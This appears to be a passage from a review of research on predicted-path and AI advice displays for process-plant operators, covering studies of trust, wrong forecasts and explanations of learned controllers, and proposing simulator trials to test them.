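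The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23, each with one more kind of support than the last. The first group had 80 possible alarms in plain white and a paper manual of procedures. The second had the same manual, but colours marked each alarm's priority. The third read the procedures on screen, and the fourth also had a box of suggestions from an AI system.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) explain how the suggestion box works in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. An influence diagram, a network of probabilities and decisions built from expert knowledge, monitors the plant for developing faults. When it predicts a failure, the box shows the cause and a shortened procedure, even before any alarm. If a step requires the operator to set a controller by hand, a policy trained by reinforcement learning supplies the exact value.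 As a precaution, the box shows this value only if it falls within the reasonable range given by the influence diagram, and otherwise shows only the range.

Each participant faced the same three faults in the same order, for 15 to 18 minutes per fault. In the first, the methanol tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and the backup was slow to start. The third was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms.

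*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 87 of the participants. On the first two faults, the group with AI advice reacted and restored the pressure sooner than the group with only on-screen procedures, and set off fewer alarms. Chance is very unlikely to explain the differences in time. On the second fault, the group with advice also chose control settings closer to the correct ones, and the consequences for the plant were milder. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the group with advice acknowledged more alarms.

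The cooling fault differed in kind as well as in difficulty, because only a field operator could repair it. The control room operator had to keep the reactor from overheating until the repair was done. A system that finds and shortens the right procedure helps less when no procedure fixes the problem. Amazu and colleagues warn against relying on the system too heavily in complex situations. The warning also matters for predicted-path displays, since operators in complex situations have the most variables to watch and the least time to watch them.

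Colouring the alarms by priority, a much simpler change, did seem to help in the flood, where the second group failed less often than the first (p = 0.034). But that is one of 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. The AI advice made no significant difference to the failure rate on any of the three faults, though with 21 people in each of the two groups, only a big difference would have shown up.

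These results do not isolate the value of a forecast, because the suggestion box combined early notice with a cause, a short procedure and sometimes an exact setting. Of these, a predicted path gives only early notice. If the depropanizer results are a guide, early notice alone would have saved some time, and the procedure and setting probably account for the better control. A fifth group, shown the predicted failure without advice, would have shown how much early notice helps on its own.

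An earlier experiment that Abbas and colleagues summarise supports the same conclusion. Thirty-two graduate students used a system that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. They made 25 per cent fewer errors and took 25 per cent less time. That system helped them choose what to do, whereas the predicted alarms only made the choice come earlier.

Abbas and colleagues also report that AI advice in the formaldehyde plant reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. This should probably not count as independent confirmation. Their 47 participants used the same plant with the same two kinds of screen as the third and fourth groups in the larger trial, and many of them may be the same people. They also treated the learned policy's suggestions as close to ideal for these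 faults, and measured participants partly by how closely they followed them. Participants who strayed further from the suggestions tended to have worse outcomes, as one would expect when the advice is right. (What people do when a forecast or a piece of advice is wrong is the subject of the next section.)

Here too, ratings did not match performance. The people with prioritised alarms and the paper manual, rather than those with the AI box, rated the support from their procedures highest, by a slight margin.

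### Explanations that show what a learned agent expects

A rollout of a learned policy is a kind of explanation. Researchers have tested similar explanations on people, usually with simple games, and the results are weaker than the idea's appeal would suggest.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, used a small grid on which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. Their method simulates what will happen under the learned policy and under an alternative that the user asks about, then describes the difference in words. They showed 82 people examples of such explanations, some about the agent's next action and some about its whole policy. People tended to prefer the ones about the policy. That fits the case for drawing a path instead of a single move, but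 it is only a preference. van der Waa and colleagues called this a pilot study and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the agent would do.

Later experiments tested users' understanding. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) showed users how an agent behaves from starting points like those it will meet in use, then asked them to choose which of several descriptions matched its behaviour. They chose correctly 36.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Users who saw examples chosen by two older methods did worse than guessing. The new method made no significant difference in a second task, where users judged how good policies were.

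The result in *ACTER* (2024) is more worrying for control rooms. The method looks back at a failure and finds a different sequence of actions that would have prevented it. In a study of sixty people recruited online, one group saw these alternative actions and the other saw only which past action could have been changed. Seeing the alternatives did not help people diagnose or correct the failure, but it made them significantly more confident (p = 0.0342). An operator who feels surer about the controller without understanding it any better is less likely to question a bad plan.

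In the user study by Narayanan and colleagues, people often preferred a complete explanation to one that showed only how the agent's choice differed from an alternative, and they never did worse with the complete one, at least when it was reasonably short. This is a reason for a "What If" tool to draw both predicted temperatures in full rather than a single curve of their difference.

The method in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows, at every step, the outcome of the agent's action next to that of a different action, so that over time the user can infer what the agent prefers. By the paper's own account, this doesn't directly explain why the agent acted as it did. The method can also show bars that break the expected reward into parts to partly explain its choice.

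It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a plant. Participants recruited online had to learn both the game and the agent in half an hour, while an operator has known the column for years and only has to learn the controller. Operators might therefore get more out of a rollout than these participants did. But a column with sixty CVs is far harder to follow than a grid with one monster. The method of testing does carry over. Asking operators whether they find a display helpful doesn't measure whether it improves their predictions, so whoever approves a display should ask them to predict something, such as whether the controller will cut the steam in the next ten minutes or whether the tray will cross its limit, and compare their answers with and without the display.

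### From students at a simulator to operators in a control room

Most participants in the simulated-plant experiments were students who knew enough chemical engineering to follow the process. Students are much easier to recruit than operators, but nobody knows whether forecasts would help operators more or less. Experienced operators can already predict much of what their plant will do, so a forecast may tell them less that is new. They may also be better at spotting a forecast that makes no sense. Adhitya and colleagues say that a study with operators would give stronger evidence, and that a fair test would need a much larger simulated plant, because a real operator's area can be many times the size of a single column.

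How much forecasts help also depends on the speed of the plant. In the depropanizer study, the last alarm of the longest sequence came just over four minutes after the start. The forecasts showed people what would happen within a minute, and many of them could have simply waited to see it. Operators of a slow refinery column would have to wait much longer, so forecasts may well help more there than these experiments suggest, provided they are accurate enough over the longer horizon.

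The experiments also differ from the job of supervising an MPC, in which the operator has to decide whether to leave the controller alone and most of the time should. The depropanizer and formaldehyde faults all called for a diagnosis or an intervention, and the participants knew they were there to deal with a problem. An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot reproduce the frame of mind of an operator who has watched a controller run well for three weeks, or the several other jobs that operator usually has to do.

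A trial designed for this decision would need two kinds of case. In some, the controller does something odd but correct, like the MPC on the paper machine that let one moisture fall to rescue another. In others, the controller is wrong and the operator should step in. The two need separate scores, as an invented example shows:

| 40 cases, of which the controller is right in 30 | Without forecast | With forecast |
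|---|---|---|
| Operator needlessly switches the controller off | 9 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Operator leaves a faulty controller running | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct decisions overall | 28 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The display in this example raises the share of correct decisions and keeps the controller in service longer, and a plant manager would see both improvements. But it also doubles the number of faults that operators miss, which the overall share of correct decisions doesn't show. Whether the improvements outweigh the extra missed faults depends on the consequences of missing a fault.

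Such a trial needs about 290 independent decisions in each condition to detect an improvement from 70 to 80 per cent correct, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent statistical power. Twenty operators could each judge 15 cases per condition. But if each case runs for two hours, as it might on a slow column, that takes each operator 30 hours per condition, and the faulty cases need about as many decisions again. Researchers can speed up the simulator, but that removes the waiting that a forecast is meant to help with. The time required is probably one reason why the published experiments use fast plants and students.

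The gap in evidence is wider for learned controllers. Participants in the formaldehyde experiment were given settings from a learned policy, but they made the changes themselves and could reject the suggested settings. Participants in the game experiments only watched an agent. Neither group had to decide whether to take over from a learned controller that was already running the plant.

A plant that installs a predicted-path display can collect some of the missing evidence itself. It could show the curves in alternate weeks, or on one of two similar units, and log every time an operator switches the controller off, changes a limit or takes a variable away from it. An engineer who does not know which weeks had the curves would then judge from the records whether each intervention was justified. The engineer would also have to look for times when someone should have intervened but didn't,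 because the log would not include them. This comparison is cruder than a laboratory experiment, since feeds and crews change from week to week, but it studies the plant's own operators at their own consoles during their normal work.

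## How wrong forecasts mislead the people who read them

A wrong forecast can lead an operator to do nothing when intervention is needed, or to intervene when it isn't. Over time, wrong forecasts can also lead operators to check fewer measurements or stop looking at the forecast. Most experiments on these effects used cockpits, cars or small simulated plants, where people found out quickly that a prediction had failed.

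### Four mistakes and the decisions behind them

On the fouled column described earlier, the tray temperature stays 1.5 °C above target while every new forecast shows it falling. The operator must choose between cutting the feed now and giving the controller another half-hour, and each forecast makes waiting seem reasonable. By the time the steam reaches its low limit, the operator can no longer make a gentle correction.

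Now suppose the forecast shows the tray reaching 84 °C, above its limit of 83 °C, when it would have peaked at 82.5 °C without intervention. The operator cuts the feed or switches the controller off. The tray stays below its limit, and the operator will probably credit the warning. The plant loses production, and nobody learns that the forecast was wrong.

Operators who trust the forecast curve can also end up checking less. For example, a steam valve that is stuck fully open shows up in the measured steam flow but not in the temperature forecast. An operator would only have to open one more trend to see the fault, but may not bother if the forecast is convincing.

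Wrong forecasts can also lead operators to give up on a good display. If a display is right nine times out of ten, with independent errors, 26 per cent of operators will see at least two misses in their first ten forecasts. Those who ignore it from then on will miss its correct warnings too.

A console that flags predicted limit crossings can trade missed crossings against false alarms by changing its alert threshold. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, separate an alerting system's threshold from its reliability. A lower threshold flags more real crossings and raises more false alarms, but it does not make the forecast better at distinguishing real crossings from false ones.

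### Judging how far a path may stray

Operators could protect themselves from wrong forecasts if they knew how inaccurate forecasts tend to be. But in *Effect of Visualization Training on Uncertain Spatial Trajectory Predictions*, Pugh, Wickens and colleagues (2018) note that people find uncertain paths hard to predict and are often overconfident about them.

In one experiment, 83 people predicted where a moving object would be on a map. They saw its starting point and an uncertain estimate of a later position, guessed where it would be after three times as much time had passed, and then saw the answer. After 20 attempts, they estimated the chance that the object would end up inside various circles. They had learned the average path fairly well, but for circles near the end of that path they estimated a 40 per cent chance when the true chance was 32 per cent. People who predicted the average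 path well were no better than others at judging the spread.

The experimenters interpreted this as overconfidence, but that may be only part of the explanation. Participants overestimated the chances of the outer circles even more, whereas someone who was only too sure of the average path would have underestimated them. They may have had trouble with probabilities in general, although the effect appeared again when the experimenters asked for frequencies. In either case, people who know where the tray usually goes don't seem to learn from that how often it goes somewhere else. A display should therefore draw the range of past errors from the hindcasts instead of leaving operators to estimate it. In another experiment, people also predicted curved paths poorly, and most responses in a process plant are curves.

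### Trust after a fault

In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray studied how faults affect trust, using a simulated, semi-automatic pasteurisation plant that participants could run automatically or by hand. They used a regression to find what changed participants' trust, then fitted a "trust transfer function", an equation for how trust develops over time. Control engineers use the same kind of equation to describe, for example, how a tray temperature responds to steam.

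Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that trust also responded with a lag, with the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. An operator may therefore still trust a display just after it begins to fail, and distrust it for a while after an engineer fixes it.

Self-confidence, as well as trust, helped explain what people did. Lee found that the two together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of automatic control. Someone who distrusts the controller but also doubts their own ability to run the column by hand may leave it on. Bainbridge (1983) points out that taking over a process plant requires manual control skills, and that diagnosing the fault requires cognitive skills as well. The same bad forecast could therefore lead a confident operator to take over too soon and an operator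 who is out of practice to keep watching.

In later experiments with simulated pasteurisers, any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. If displays work the same way, forecast errors that the controller easily corrects will still make operators trust the display less. Trust recovered in those simulators when the machines ran without faults for a while.

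### Planned paths in automated cars

*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments that come closest to testing predicted paths on people who did not choose the actions. In the first experiment, 280 people each watched a two-minute video from inside a simulated automated car. Twelve groups saw the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other vehicles, drawn in different shapes and colours, and a thirteenth saw no paths. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The predictions were always right, because the software drew them from predetermined routes.

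In the second experiment, 238 people watched almost seven minutes of footage from real roads. Depending on their group, they saw the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both, or neither. Trust averaged 3.71 on a five-point scale with the planned path and 3.41 without it, a small effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.004), although a simpler comparison of the four groups was not (p = 0.09).

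The experiment can't show whether people trusted the car because its forecasts were good. Everyone who saw a planned path saw the same one, so no group saw a worse forecast that might have lowered their trust. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that testing calibration, meaning whether trust matches the car's real ability, would require comparing different levels of ability.

However, there is some evidence that ratings can rise when performance has not changed. In a study by Colley and colleagues, every group watched the same drive, but people who saw only the other vehicles' predicted paths rated the car's braking and acceleration at 5.62 out of 7, against 4.88 for people who saw no paths. For steering, the ratings were 6.03 and 5.14. A person was driving, and software calculated the "planned" path after the ride. The researchers think this path differed little from the actual drive, and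 no participant mentioned a difference. People who see a rollout drawn beside a model-free policy could likewise credit the controller with planning that it never did.

The paper's abstract also says that showing other vehicles' paths improved perceived safety, but its tests found no significant difference in perceived safety.

Showing uncertainty may limit this unearned trust. Colley and colleagues coloured each path from blue (certain) to red (uncertain), and one participant wrote that the colours made them doubt whether the car could drive. They also describe an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which bars showing the automation's certainty lowered trust and led people to take over sooner. But according to Colley and colleagues, *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) provides evidence that greater openness can also prevent trust from falling after a malfunction. Stable trust would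 help a plant after a single sensor glitch, but operators ought to trust the forecast less after the first sign of a lasting model error.

Colley and colleagues report only ratings, because their participants watched a video and could not take control. A presenter at the National Academies warned in 2021 against measuring trust in place of dependence on automation, because the two are often weakly correlated.

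### Whether an imperfect forecast is better than none

One argument is that even a mediocre forecast can only add information, because the measurements are still on the screen and an operator can disregard the forecast when it doesn't fit them.

The best support for this argument comes from aviation research. In *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, Wickens and Morphew (1997) had 18 pilots avoid other aircraft in a simulator, using three displays that differed in how much they predicted about the other aircraft. Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007) later studied the effect of wrong predictions in *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*. They asked 24 pilots to estimate when and how closely another aircraft would pass. The pilots could see the traffic and an alert that put the miss distance into the right category on 83 per cent of trials. About half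 of them used the alerts to make better estimates than pilots without alerts, especially on difficult trials, and the wrong alerts did no measurable harm.

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis, tested the part of the argument about raw data. Students advised a school on whether to close, with six inches of snow or more as the threshold for closing. The forecasts led to the right decision on either 70 or 90 per cent of trials. Each student saw ten forecasts without supporting data and ten with a map of the storm and symbols for temperature, humidity and pressure.

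In the first experiment, the raw data matched the forecast even when the forecast was wrong, much as current plant readings can't show a disturbance that will arrive in an hour. In the second, the data matched the snow that later fell, so a careful reader could have caught the forecast's errors.

| Effect of adding raw data | Data agreed with the forecast (208 students) | Data agreed with the outcome (163 students) |
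|---|---|---|
| Trust on seeing each forecast | Higher | Higher |
| How often students followed the forecast | No clear change | Lower |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No clear change |

The second experiment is more discouraging than the first because the students had the data they needed to catch the bad forecasts. They became more willing to overrule the forecasts, but not at the right moments. Even so, 84 per cent preferred having the data, and 63 per cent wrongly thought the forecasts that came with it were more accurate.

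Raw data can still be useful in a control room. Short did not tell the students how to combine the symbols, and two symbols pointing to heavy snow could mean anything from four to six inches, a range that includes the threshold for closing. A steam flow that no longer follows its setpoint is much easier to interpret, at least for someone who knows to look for it.

Short also thinks students relied too much on the forecasts that were right 70 per cent of the time, which they followed 82 to 85 per cent of the time, but this criticism seems mistaken for the first experiment. The students could not tell which forecasts were wrong, so following every one would have given 70 per cent correct decisions, whereas following a random 70 per cent of them would have given only 58 per cent. Operators would lose accuracy in the same way if they occasionally ignored a fairly good forecast just to be careful,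 without a reason to doubt that particular forecast.

The students did doubt forecasts more when the predicted snowfall was close to six inches. An MPC usually runs at its limits, so most of the forecasts its operators read would be near a threshold.

Reviews of the wider research disagree about how much it helps to show people what automation is doing. Short summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that this transparency reduced errors by a standardised effect of 1.02 in routine work. When the automation failed, transparency still reduced errors, but only by 0.44, and it increased people's dependence on the automation by 0.92, compared with 0.22 in routine work.

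Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) are more sceptical in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for Idaho National Laboratory. They reviewed tests of the most prominent model of what automation should show people, which US military researchers developed. Performance improved as the model predicted in some tests but not in others. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Displays supposedly built to the same model also showed different things, so it is hard to say what the experiments tested. Skraaning and colleagues call the evidence for the model's predictions "not compelling", but they don't recommend that designers hide automation. They discuss the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a case in which designers deliberately made an automatic function invisible to pilots.

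An imperfect forecast is probably better than none if it is usually right and the measurement that would expose its errors is next to it on the screen. Both were true for the pilots in the alerting experiment. The argument for imperfect forecasts is much weaker when an operator has to open three pages to find the steam flow, even though the raw data is available.

### From cockpits and cars to slow plants

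Pilots and passengers find out quickly whether a prediction was right. The algorithm used by Colley and colleagues predicted three seconds ahead, and Short's students saw the snowfall on the next screen. On a column with a one-minute control cycle, the console replaces an hour-long forecast sixty times before anyone can tell whether it was right. A twelve-hour shift contains only twelve such forecasts that don't overlap, most of them made when little was happening. Operators will therefore take longer to form an opinion of the display and base it on fewer cases. If trust takes several trials to adjust, as Lee found, the adjustment could take days on a slow plant, although nobody has measured this.

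Slow plants give operators more time to check a forecast. A driver has a second or two to doubt a planned path, whereas a column operator can open the steam trend, call the field and still act before the tray reaches its limit. But waiting is also more tempting on a slow plant, because it is usually right. The operator in the first section who added a second tonne of steam should have waited, and training teaches people to avoid that mistake. A forecast that keeps wrongly predicting a recovery encourages operators to wait even when waiting is harmful.

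Drivers can also see the road through the windscreen, independently of the car's software. Control room operators have only their instruments, one of which may be the cause of the bad forecast.

Overconfidence may be worse for a two-hour path than for a three-second one, because research on prediction suggests that people's confidence falls more slowly than their knowledge as they look further ahead. The aviation and driving results are good evidence that people can misuse a forecast in these ways, but poor evidence of how often this would happen on a column or how long it would last.

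### A trial for one plant

A plant could measure how wrong forecasts mislead its qualified operators by testing them on its own simulator. One group would use the normal MPC screens, and another would use the same screens with the predicted path added. The groups should be separate, because an operator who has just been misled by a forecast will be warier in the next scenario, whether or not it includes a forecast. Herdener, Wickens and colleagues (2016) made a similar comparison in *Anchoring and Adjustment With Spatial Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, giving people accurate, inaccurate or no information about a future path.

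For the column, the scenarios might be:

| Forecast | What the display shows | What the simulated plant does | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The tray rises to its limit and levels off | The same | Leave the controller on |
| Drifting | The tray always returns to target | Fouling keeps it high, and it climbs once the steam reaches its low limit | Cut the feed before the steam reaches that limit |
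| Badly wrong, trouble hidden | The tray turns back towards target after each move | It moves further away, because the steam model has the wrong sign | Switch the controller off and set the steam by hand |
| Badly wrong, false trouble | The tray crosses its limit in 40 minutes | It peaks half a degree below the limit | Leave the controller on |

The plant should behave the same way for both groups until someone intervenes. Each scenario would run for two hours in real time. Operators should have other work, such as phone calls and a second unit to watch, or they will study the forecast more closely than they would on shift.

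Six scenarios would take each operator two days. The first two forecasts would be correct, to give operators some reason to trust the display. In the third scenario, half the operators would see the drifting forecast and half would see the one that hides trouble. The fourth forecast would be correct again, to show whether operators still use the display after a wrong forecast. The remaining two wrong forecasts would come last. Half the forecasts would be wrong, far more than any plant should accept, and operators would become suspicious. The main comparison should therefore use only the third scenario, where a wrong forecast is still a surprise.

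Takeover time should be measured from the moment the measurements alone justify stepping in, because a fault may begin twenty minutes before anyone could reasonably notice it. Experienced engineers should decide beforehand when that moment is. Operators who never step in must stay in the analysis as "no takeover within two hours", because leaving them out would remove the worst cases and make the display look better.

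The software can record how often the tray temperature exceeds its limit and by how many degree-minutes, so that 1 °C over for ten minutes counts as 10. It should also count needless takeovers and log which trends operators open, to show whether they now read the forecast instead of the measurements.

To measure whether operators detect the bad forecast, the display could include a button marked "I doubt this forecast" and record the time of each press. Presses during correct forecasts matter too, because someone who doubts every forecast will detect all the bad ones. After each scenario, both groups could view a short stretch of another recorded run and give a range that they are 80 per cent sure will contain the tray temperature half an hour later. If only half of those ranges contain the true value, the operators are overconfident. This question should wait until after the scenario because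 asking it earlier would prompt operators to think ahead, which is the forecast's purpose.

If 80 per cent of operators without a forecast step in on time in the third scenario, a trial with about 23 operators in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 40 per cent among those with a forecast. The trial would need 46 operators and 552 hours of simulator time, more than most single plants can spare, so several sites with similar columns would have to share the work. A third group of 23 operators could test a remedy, such as drawing earlier forecasts as faint lines behind the measurements.

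Even a trial of this size would miss moderate harm. If 80 per cent of operators in both groups stepped in on time, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 23 percentage points worse with the forecast to 23 points better. Before the trial, the sites should agree how large an increase in missed faults they would tolerate, and recruit enough operators to rule out an increase that large.
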